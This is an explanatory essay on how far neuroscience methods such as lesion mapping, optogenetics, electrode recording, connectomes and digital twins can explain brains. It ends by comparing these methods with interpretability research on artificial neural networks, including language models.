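Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places, so a method that looks for overlap between their lesions fails. As *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders* explains, lesion network mapping starts from the hypothesis that these lesions all belong to one network, and that damage anywhere in it can cause the symptom. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced the technique in 2015. It doesn't require scans of the patients' own brain activity, because researchers place each lesion on a map of *functional connectivity* from about 1,000 healthy people. This map records how closely the BOLD signals of different regions rise and fall together while a person rests. Researchers use it to find the regions connected to each lesion, then look for regions that are connected to most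 of the patients' lesions.

Martijn van den Heuvel tried this on schizophrenia in late 2024 and noticed that the published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression. He went on to find much the same network in papers on migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, trace the resemblance to the arithmetic. Divide the brain into 1,000 regions and let C be the table of connectivity between every pair. Leaving out the thresholds that some studies apply, the procedure comes down to

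network map = m₁C + m₂C + … + mₙC

where each m is a list of zeros with a 1 at the region a patient has lost. Multiplying m by C picks out one row of the table, so the map is a sum of rows. If 1,000 patients had one lesion each, in 1,000 different regions, the sum would include every row once. It would then show only how strongly each region is connected to the rest of a healthy brain, and it would be the same map for any disease.

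Real studies have far fewer patients, but the sum approaches this limit quickly. With 10 scattered lesions, the map's correlation with the total for the whole table was already above 0.44, and with 20 to 25, a typical number, it was above 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps and found a statistically significant trace of the total in 78. They also moved lesions to random places. For a set of lesions that disturb people's sense of controlling their own actions, the median correlation between the real map and the randomised ones was 0.75 with one way of moving them and 0.84 with another. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* counted more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials that relied on the method, several of which use its maps to decide where to stimulate patients' brains.

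Fox and Shan Siddiqi, who also uses the method, reply that they knew about the shared pattern and already correct for it. As Askham reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (2026), they compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions that cause others, and keep only what differs. They say the critique left out this step. Van den Heuvel doubts that any extra test can help when every map comes from the same table. František Váša, who has not used the method, takes a position between the two, since he thinks maps can be very similar and still contain some information about a particular condition.

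The best evidence for Váša's position comes from *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They moved each set of lesions around the brain at random 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and looked for areas where the real map exceeded the random ones. They found such areas in the visual cortex for lesions that impair vision, in regions including the hippocampus for lesions that cause amnesia, and in the putamen, a structure involved in movement, for lesions linked to stuttering. They found none for migraine or for a mixture of unrelated lesions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also used random lesions as a comparison, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed. The method therefore seems able to find something when lesions cluster in informative places, but many of the published networks are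 probably not specific to the condition they are named after.

A map that passes this test still consists of correlations in healthy people. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out that such a map cannot establish which connection produces the symptom, or whether a doctor should excite or inhibit the target. They propose testing the candidates in animals first.

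### Switching cells off

In an animal, researchers can choose which cells to disable and for how long. One way is to inject muscimol, a drug that inhibits nearby neurons for a few hours. Another is *optogenetics*. Researchers use a virus or genetic engineering to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive microbial protein, then shine light on them through an optical fibre. Depending on the protein, the light makes the cells fire or stops them from firing, within milliseconds. Unlike a stroke, optogenetics can affect one type of cell and leave its neighbours alone.

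*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tested in zebra finches whether disrupting a behaviour by silencing a brain area shows that the area helps produce it. A male finch learns one courtship song and repeats it with little variation. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and another, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much as before, so Nif appeared unnecessary.

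Then they silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song had degraded into something like the babbling of a young finch, or of an adult whose HVC has been destroyed. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not explain the change. On this evidence, Nif appeared essential to the song.

The team then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side, to find out what had happened in those two days. The procedure worked well enough for analysis in four of 11 birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their early attempts were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal. HVC's pattern of activity during singing had also returned, and its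 timing recovered mostly overnight, when the birds were not practising.

Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not in the first hours after losing Nif's input. They suggest that HVC's neurons then adjust their own excitability until they can fire normally again. A computer model of HVC recovered in this way, but the researchers did not observe the adjustment in the experiment. They found the same conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex ruined the timing. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of those rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

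The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi says in Williams's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that others could have suspected such effects but nobody had shown them so explicitly. According to Reardon's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), the mismatch did not surprise Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, because the brain changes on several timescales and any one manipulation may capture only part of what happens. The size and length of the disturbance matter too. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light for a fifth of a second on the fibres that run from Nif to HVC did not change the songs of four birds. Recording in other areas during the manipulation could catch more of these effects, but optogenetic studies seldom record beyond the spot they illuminate (Watkins de Jong, 2023).

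### When the rest of the brain fills in

The opposite mistake is to see no deficit and conclude that an area does nothing. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing either one impairs an animal only briefly, but losing both causes a lasting impairment. Someone who studied the lesions one at a time would have little reason to think either area mattered much.

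Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues observed this kind of backup in 2016. In their experiment, a mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, waited, and then licked to the left or right depending on where the pole had been. *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex* describes a version of the task with a 1.3-second wait. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area near the front of the cortex, fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick. Each hemisphere has its own ALM.

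The researchers used light to silence the ALM on one side of the brain early in the wait. Its planning activity vanished, but once the light went off, the part of the pattern that predicted the lick quickly returned to roughly where it would have been without the interruption. Other differences caused by the silencing could persist. When the researchers silenced both sides together, the planning activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond, so the undisturbed hemisphere had evidently been restoring the activity in the other. They also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain planning activity on its own.

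An experimenter who silenced only one ALM at the start of the wait might have concluded that it had no part in planning. The timing also matters, because in earlier experiments reviewed in *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, silencing one side during the wait biased mice towards licking on that side. Other regions may also keep track of a plan. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that disrupting the output of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, made planning activity in ALM collapse. The activity came back quickly when the disruption stopped, even after disruption on both sides, which suggests that some other region had kept the information.

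Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude from Li's experiment that researchers can learn how parts depend on one another by comparing the effects of different disruptions. They add that language models, too, can partly compensate for a disabled component. Comparing disruptions soon requires many experiments, however. There are 45 ways to silence two of ten areas and 4,950 ways to silence two of a hundred, even without varying the timing.

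### Stimulating a brain

Stimulation tests whether activity in some cells is enough to produce an effect. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues gave mice electric shocks in one box and used genetic engineering to label the hippocampal cells that were active at the time. They later moved the mice to another box, where they had never been shocked, and used light to make the labelled cells fire. The mice froze, as frightened mice do. Reactivating those cells was therefore enough to bring back at least the fearful part of the memory, although this doesn't explain how the cells store it.

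Researchers can do much less to people. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the cortex beneath it. The pulse affects roughly a square centimetre or more and does not directly reach deep structures. It can still settle questions that scans leave open. Imaging had shown that the visual cortex becomes active when people who have been blind since early childhood read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses there while such people were reading, and the blind readers made more mistakes. The pulses did not affect sighted volunteers in the same way when they felt embossed letters. This suggests that the blind readers' visual cortex was contributing to the task, although the disturbance may also have spread to connected areas.

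Electrodes inside the skull are more precise. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported on an epilepsy patient with electrodes over the face-selective area that Kanwisher's group had located with fMRI. When they passed a current through two of the electrodes, the patient said that Parvizi's face had changed into somebody else's. Other objects changed much less, and nothing happened when the doctors only pretended to stimulate. This is some of the best evidence that the area contributes to seeing faces, because it combines brain imaging, a causal test and the patient's own description. But stimulation can be useful without being well understood. Surgeons have treated Parkinson's disease with implanted stimulators for decades, while researchers still argue about how the stimulation relieves the symptoms.

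### How many cells can anyone record?

A thin electrode beside a neuron picks up the voltage of its spikes and those of its neighbours. Software uses each spike's shape, and where on the electrode it is strongest, to assign it to a cell, with some errors. For most of the twentieth century, researchers recorded one cell or a few at a time. The Neuropixels probe, introduced in 2017, is a silicon needle about as wide as a human hair. It has 960 recording sites along one centimetre and can record from 384 of them at once. Unlike fMRI, it records the spikes of individual cells to the millisecond.

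The largest project to use these probes is the International Brain Laboratory, whose member laboratories all train mice on one task with the same equipment. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026) describes the method as getting "lots of mice to do very boring things for a long time". A striped pattern appears on one side of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drink. In 2025 the group published a brain-wide map of activity during this task, made with 699 probe insertions in 139 mice across 12 laboratories. The map covers 279 brain areas and 621,733 neurons, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single, well-separated cells.

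Information about the pattern appeared first, and briefly, in areas known to handle vision. Signals related to the mouse's choice, its movements and its reward were spread across much of the brain. The map shows no single place where a mouse makes a decision, though some of the activity may reflect a decision that other areas have already made. Recordings alone cannot distinguish activity that helps produce a decision from activity that follows one, but the map can help researchers choose where to intervene next.

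A mouse brain contains about 71 million neurons. The full count in the map is therefore equivalent to

621,733 ÷ 71,000,000 ≈ 0.9%

of one brain, but nobody recorded 0.9% of any mouse. Each animal contributed about 4,500 neurons on average, or one in 16,000, usually over several sessions. A single probe insertion yielded about 890, or one in 80,000, and counting only the well-separated cells makes the fractions about eight times smaller. The signals that one neuron sends to another, which researchers would need to follow a computation from cell to cell, mostly pass between cells that nobody is recording.

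Microscopes can record more cells than electrodes can, but more slowly. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. In 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's group used this method to record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, or 1.4% of its brain, roughly twice a second. In 2013 Misha Ahrens and colleagues were able to record more than 80% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a young zebrafish's brain because it is small and transparent. But the glow lasts far longer than a spike, so these recordings blur the timing that an electrode preserves. No method can yet record nearly all the neurons in a brain of any appreciable size at the speed at which they fire.

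### Single cells in people

Some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs have electrodes in their brains for a week or two while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record individual neurons. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed eight such patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One hippocampal unit responded to seven different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers came to call these *concept cells* because they seem to respond to a particular person or thing regardless of how it looks.

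The name suggests a closer match between a cell and a concept than the data support. The patients saw only about a hundred pictures each, and the researchers chose many of them because the patients knew the people in them. A later analysis by the same group estimated that a given picture activates about 0.5% of the neurons in this part of the brain. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, then

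0.0054 × 10,000 = 54 and 0.0054 × 30,000 = 162

so a typical cell would respond to somewhere between 50 and 160 of them. The experimenters happened to find one that the Aniston cell liked. They had no time to look for the others, and no way of finding the millions of other cells that presumably responded to her. The study does show that single neurons can respond to something as abstract as a person's identity. It does not show what the rest of the brain does with the response, or what would happen if the cell fell silent.

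Researchers have since used Neuropixels probes in human brains as well. In 2023, Matthew Leonard, Edward Chang and colleagues reported recordings from eight people who listened to speech while awake during brain surgery. The probes recorded 685 neurons at nine sites in the part of the cortex that processes speech sounds, or about 76 per site. By the usual estimate, the brain has 86 billion neurons, so the probes recorded about one in a billion at a time. Nearby cells at different depths often responded to different features of speech, such as particular kinds of consonant or changes in pitch. A brain scanner would have averaged their responses together.

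Permanent implants can decode speech accurately even from such a small sample of neurons. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man whose speech was almost impossible to understand because of ALS. Using signals from 256 electrodes in the area that controls speech movements, a computer turned his attempts to talk into text from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 97% of the words right. The system was far more accurate than decoders that work from outside the skull, and the man could use it to talk to his family. Like those decoders, it works without anyone knowing how the brain chooses the words.

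No ethics committee would let researchers damage a healthy person's brain or put electrodes into it purely for research. Implanting electrodes can cause bleeding or infection, and scar tissue may weaken the signal over the years. Researchers therefore work with patients, and study the areas near where doctors have placed electrodes for medical reasons. Patients in hospital for epilepsy may be tired, medicated or recovering from a seizure, and they must be free to refuse without any effect on their care. During surgery, researchers may have less than half an hour for a study. Optogenetics would require genetically altering a person's neurons, which doctors have tried mainly in the eye, to restore some vision to blind people. Researchers can use mice or monkeys to study many questions, but these animals don't have language, so nearly everything scientists know about single neurons and speech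 comes from these few patients.

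## Would a full wiring diagram or a working copy explain a brain?

Electrodes record a small sample of a brain's cells and seldom reveal how those cells are connected. Anyone with an artificial network's weights knows every connection and its strength, and can run the network as often as they like. Neuroscientists have come close to this access in a few cases. They have mapped almost all the wiring of a worm and a fruit fly, a map called a *connectome*, and have trained computer models that imitate parts of a brain well enough to replace those parts in some experiments. If poor access were the main obstacle to understanding brains, understanding should have improved most in these cases.

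### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite, which most laboratories study, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, which they had traced by hand through electron microscope images of very thin slices. The map had gaps, mainly in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, some researchers filled these gaps by assuming, without good reason, that a few fully traced neurons were typical of the rest.

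Forty years later, researchers can explain some of the worm's behaviour from its circuits, including how it backs away from a touch on the head. But nobody can use the diagram to predict in general what a worm will do. Henry argues that AI is not a black box and compares it to the worm, which he would not call a black box either, even though people still disagree about what its wiring does. The comparison leaves open why a complete diagram has explained so little.

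Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the diagram predicts where signals go. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow when active. They held each of 113 worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for up to half a second while the microscope recorded the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), activating the first neuron changed the second's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

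A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the researchers could not simply compare these responses with the number of synapses between each pair. Instead they simulated the whole network. They used synapse counts as the strengths of the connections, estimated from gene activity whether each one was excitatory or inhibitory, and stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time. They scored the predictions with a standard measure of fit:

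R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

The simulation scored below 0, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But many neurons did not respond to a neighbour wired directly to them, and others responded strongly to neurons with almost no path to them.

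One problem is that a wiring diagram does not show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the worm's AFD neuron can inhibit the AIY neuron with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases another chemical. Randi and colleagues had a computer choose the strengths and signs that best matched their recordings, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so the diagram also had to be missing some signaling routes.

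They found some of these routes by stimulating a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Three types of neuron responded strongly, although the simulation predicted no response. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can drift between cells without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than signals in normal worms, but still not well, so neuropeptides do not account for the whole discrepancy.

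The engineered strain was unhealthy, crawling at less than a fifth of normal speed even before the researchers immobilised it, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Drifting peptides may also matter more in a tiny worm than in a large brain. Even so, the measured map of signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the anatomy did. Later models have reproduced parts of that activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reproduces it for a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still leave out signalling beyond the synapses.

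### The fruit fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images of one female's brain, and professional proofreaders, fly researchers and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 17,000 person-years and a human brain about 20 million, although better software should reduce these figures.

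The map revealed things about the brain's organisation that recordings from scattered cells could not have. About 85% of the neurons have all their synapses inside the brain, so the brain communicates mostly with itself. These include 524 neurons that run from the central brain back to the visual areas, where half of all neurons receive at least five synapses from this group. The central brain must therefore influence vision at an early stage, though nobody knows what most of the 524 neurons do. The map also showed that signals from any one of the senses could reach almost every neuron in the central brain. This makes the wiring harder to interpret, because a path from the eye to a neuron is little evidence that the neuron is involved in vision.

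The map leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because the images were not sharp enough to identify them. The software detected about 130 million chemical synapses, but the team could assign the receiving side to a corrected neuron in only 45% of cases. They inferred which neurotransmitter each neuron releases from the neuron's appearance, and used that to infer whether it excites or inhibits other cells. For simplicity, they assumed one such transmitter per neuron, although some fly neurons are known to release more than one.

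Researchers have nevertheless used fly wiring to predict function. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues reported building an artificial network with the real connections between 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The properties of individual neurons and the strengths of individual synapses were unknown, so they set those values by training the network to detect movement in videos. They did not fit it to any recordings from flies, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, it correctly predicted that cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and cells called T5 to moving dark ones.

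To build the network, the researchers needed both the wiring diagram and the knowledge that this part of the brain detects motion. In Marr's terms, they used what the system computes to fill in missing details of the hardware. They knew what it computes because biologists had studied fly vision for decades. The same approach would be much harder for the 524 feedback neurons, whose purpose is unknown.

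Philip Shiu and colleagues used less information in another study that year. They simulated the whole fly brain, giving every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and basing the connections on synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which could make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The team tested many of these predictions in real flies, and about nine in ten were correct. This result is compatible with that of Randi and colleagues, because the path from taste to feeding is fairly short, and predicting which neurons become active is easier than predicting the size of every response, as Randi and colleagues tried to do. Wiring can be a good guide to activity in a strong, direct pathway even if it is a poor guide to activity across a whole nervous system.

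The female map stops at the neck, cutting off the 1,303 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 an international group published a map of a male fly that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the count as 166,700 neurons, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* reports that they all come from one animal. Researchers can now follow a pathway from the eye to the neurons that move a leg or wing without combining maps of different flies. They can also compare the sexes, which differ in behaviours such as courtship and fighting. An earlier version of the study reported a few hundred types of neuron that exist in only one sex. This narrows the search for the neurons behind those behaviours, but experimenters still have to activate or silence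 these neurons to find out what they do.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, advised neuroscientists not to bother asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, MICrONS, that came close to providing both. Researchers first recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched film clips and moving patterns. They then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days of round-the-clock work, and imaged the slices with five electron microscopes over six months. The reconstruction covers about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion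 synapses.

The anatomy alone helped researchers classify cells, since some types that look alike connect to different cells. To learn how the connections relate to vision, they also needed the recordings. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) found that excitatory neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to one another, even across layers or areas of the cortex. Researchers already knew of this "like-to-like" pattern within the first visual area, but not how widely it applied. Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, and a similar pattern developed. Removing like-to-like connections from these networks harmed their performance more than removing random ones, which suggests a reason for the pattern, though nobody has done the same experiment in the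 mouse.

Like-to-like wiring is a statistical tendency, so it does not explain how any particular group of cells recognises a shape. The data are also incomplete because the team recorded only excitatory neurons, had corrected the tracing of only some cells, and could not follow axons that leave the block. Crick asked for the firing of every neuron, but the team recorded calcium signals, which are too slow to show individual spikes clearly.

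### Working copies

The MICrONS recordings also helped researchers build a *digital twin*, an artificial network trained to respond as a particular animal's neurons do. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published one in 2025. They first trained a shared network on recordings from several mice watching action films, as Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* recounts. This network turns a video into a large set of visual features. To model a new mouse, the researchers fit an image location and a set of feature weights for each of its neurons, which takes much less data than training a new network. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how they did this for the MICrONS mouse and related each neuron's fitted values to its anatomy. The model could also predict responses to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving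 dots.

Researchers can test a digital twin on far more images than any mouse would sit through. In 2019, Edgar Walker, Tolias and colleagues used an earlier model to design the image it predicted would excite each neuron most, then showed these images to the same mice. The real neurons responded more strongly to them than to the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for this area. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curved textures. The predictive model had led researchers to a finding about the brain that they could state in a sentence and check in an animal.

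Models of the human brain have to make do with coarser data. In March 2026 Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a model that predicts a person's fMRI responses to video, sound and text. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that its accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data D:

accuracy ≈ a + b log D

Every doubling of the data therefore adds about the same improvement. The study found no sign of this levelling off, but each further step requires twice as much scanning as the one before. Even a perfect model would predict only the blood-oxygen signal, which is uncertain evidence of what the underlying neurons are doing. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that such models do not explain how receptors, or the balance of excitation and inhibition, produce the activity,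 and recommends using them alongside models designed to explain this.

Funding for this approach has grown quickly. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, released or began building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. It also reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that more data will keep improving the models. Stanford plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

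### Does prediction amount to understanding?

In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Mineault had earlier proposed building digital twins of the senses as a way to make AI safer. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brunton had made the case for including the body. A brain receives information only through the body and can affect the world only by moving it. The body's mechanics also help control movement, as when a springy leg absorbs a bump without a command from the brain. A digital twin that is shown films has no muscles, and its output doesn't affect what it is shown next.

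There are good reasons to expect these models to predict well. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that different samples of neurons from the same population show the same overall patterns of activity, and that these patterns are similar across individuals. A model trained on many recordings can therefore learn the shared patterns. But a model that predicts accurately may not work the same way as the brain.

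The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* applies an astronomy example from Keyon Vafa and colleagues to the brain. Vafa's team trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to estimate the gravitational forces involved. Its estimates made no physical sense and implied a different law of gravity for each sample of data. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits like those in its training data, rather than a general law like Newton's, which also covers falling apples and rockets.

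This does not prove that a model trained on brain data will fail in the same way, but a high score on new recordings would not rule that out. Tests that disturb the brain are more demanding. For example, a twin trained only on undisturbed mice has no data about what happens when someone silences half of a circuit, so it would have little basis for predicting that the other hemisphere can restore a mouse's planned movement. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes another kind of test in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). When several models recognise ordinary handwritten digits as well as people do, researchers can get evidence against at least one of them by designing an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then asking people what they see.

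Some critics object that these models are themselves too opaque to explain anything. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has made a more detailed case that neuroscientists have to trade understanding for accuracy. One of her examples is a method from 1986 for working out which way a monkey is moving its arm from neurons in its motor cortex. Each neuron fires most for one preferred direction, and the method adds up these directions:

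movement ≈ r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Here d is a neuron's preferred direction and r is how far its firing is above its usual rate. The method's assumptions are not quite true, but anyone can see how it works. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues used a trained network for a similar task, which was more accurate but far harder to follow. Chirimuuta argues that writing out all the network's equations would not help much, because too many terms would interact in complicated ways.

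Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that neuroscientists can still use them to understand the brain, which is their goal. On their account, a person understands something to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculations, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to change it. A complicated model can help with all of these if researchers study it after training and combine what they find with other evidence. Walker and Tolias's experiment is a good example. Their model showed that neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond more strongly to corners and checkerboards than to simple stripes, and learning this didn't require understanding every weight in the model.

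Crook and Kästner convincingly rebut the claim that accuracy *must* come at the expense of understanding, but they do not show that a model of a whole brain would be as informative as Walker's model was about single neurons. They say that a complex model can provide understanding only if interpreting it is feasible. Some neuroscientists have started trying to interpret such models with methods from AI research. The Transmitter describes a team that trained a transformer on brain recordings, then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the transformer's activity down into features that people might recognise.

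## What can be done to an artificial network that cannot be done to a brain?

To train a sparse autoencoder on a transformer, researchers must first record the transformer's activity on an enormous amount of input. They can do this with any network whose weights they have, but not with a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah lists six such advantages over neuroscience, drawing most of his examples from networks that recognise or generate images. Interpretability researchers now work mainly on large language models, and some of the six advantages have carried over better than others.

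### Olah's six advantages

A researcher can record the response of every artificial neuron to as many inputs as they like. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons do not tire, and anyone who forgot to record something can go back to exactly the same neurons. All of this is still true of language models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with publicly available weights. Its published configuration lists 64 layers with 27,648 MLP hidden units each, so it has

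64 × 27,648 = 1,769,472

artificial neurons, and a program can read all of them for every token. One insertion of a Neuropixels probe in the International Brain Laboratory's mice yielded about 890 neurons, or 2,000 times fewer. In the human patients who listened to speech during surgery, the average was 76 per site, or 23,000 times fewer. An artificial neuron is much simpler than a brain cell, but the program doesn't miss any. Storage is the main difficulty. At two bytes per neuron, one token produces 3.5 megabytes of data and a million tokens produce 3.5 terabytes, so researchers usually keep a sample and run the model again if they need more.

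The second advantage Olah lists is that a network's files contain the strength, or weight, of every connection, which the worm's connectome left out. Because the arithmetic inside each unit is also known, a person could in principle work out what a network does by reading its weights. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said researchers understood some pieces of image networks well enough to write the weights by hand. The largest circuit they had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

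Language models are harder to read this way partly because of their size and partly because of attention, which controls how much information passes between two positions in the text. A simple image network connects one neuron to the next with a fixed weight, but a transformer recalculates the amount of information passed for every input, so the weights alone do not show which words will affect which.

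The third advantage, *weight-sharing*, has weakened the most. To detect edges anywhere in a picture, an image network uses thousands of copies of the same edge detector, each applied to a different spot. The copies have identical weights, so a researcher who understands one understands them all. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, whereas the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network from Google, have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a small team to study individually.

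A language model also reuses its neurons, since it applies the same MLP at every position in the text. But the weights differ between neurons in a layer and between layers, so Qwen2.5-32B has 1.77 million distinct neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working full-time could study InceptionV1's 1,000 neurons in about a month but would need nearly 150 years for Qwen2.5-32B's. Kimi K3 has about 2.76 million neurons in a layer. If all 93 layers are alike, it has roughly 250 million in total, which is more than Olah's figure for the first visual area.

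The fourth advantage is *feature visualization*, in which researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make a chosen neuron more active. Olah values this because it helps to separate causes from correlations. A neuron that is active for photographs of dogs might be responding to ears, fur, or something often found in the background. If the resulting image contains only an ear, the neuron is probably responding to ears.

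Neuroscientists can do something similar if they use an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, as Walker and Tolias did with mice. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025) describes a study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had a model generate sentences intended to raise or lower activity in a reader's brain. Brain scans confirmed the predicted changes. Olah doubts that stand-ins are as good at establishing causes, because some features of the optimised stimulus may affect only the stand-in.

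Optimised inputs work less well on language models, because a program can change a pixel's brightness gradually but can't gradually change one word into another. It has to search through combinations of tokens, and often finds gibberish. Researchers more often search a large body of text for the passages that activate a neuron most, but these passages alone don't show which features cause the activation and which only correlate with it.

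Language models are as easy to edit as image networks. Switching off a neuron takes a few lines of code, whereas a neuroscientist would need something like optogenetics. Olah's examples include a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off certain neurons, and a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues, who stopped a game-playing network from detecting one particular enemy without damaging its other skills.

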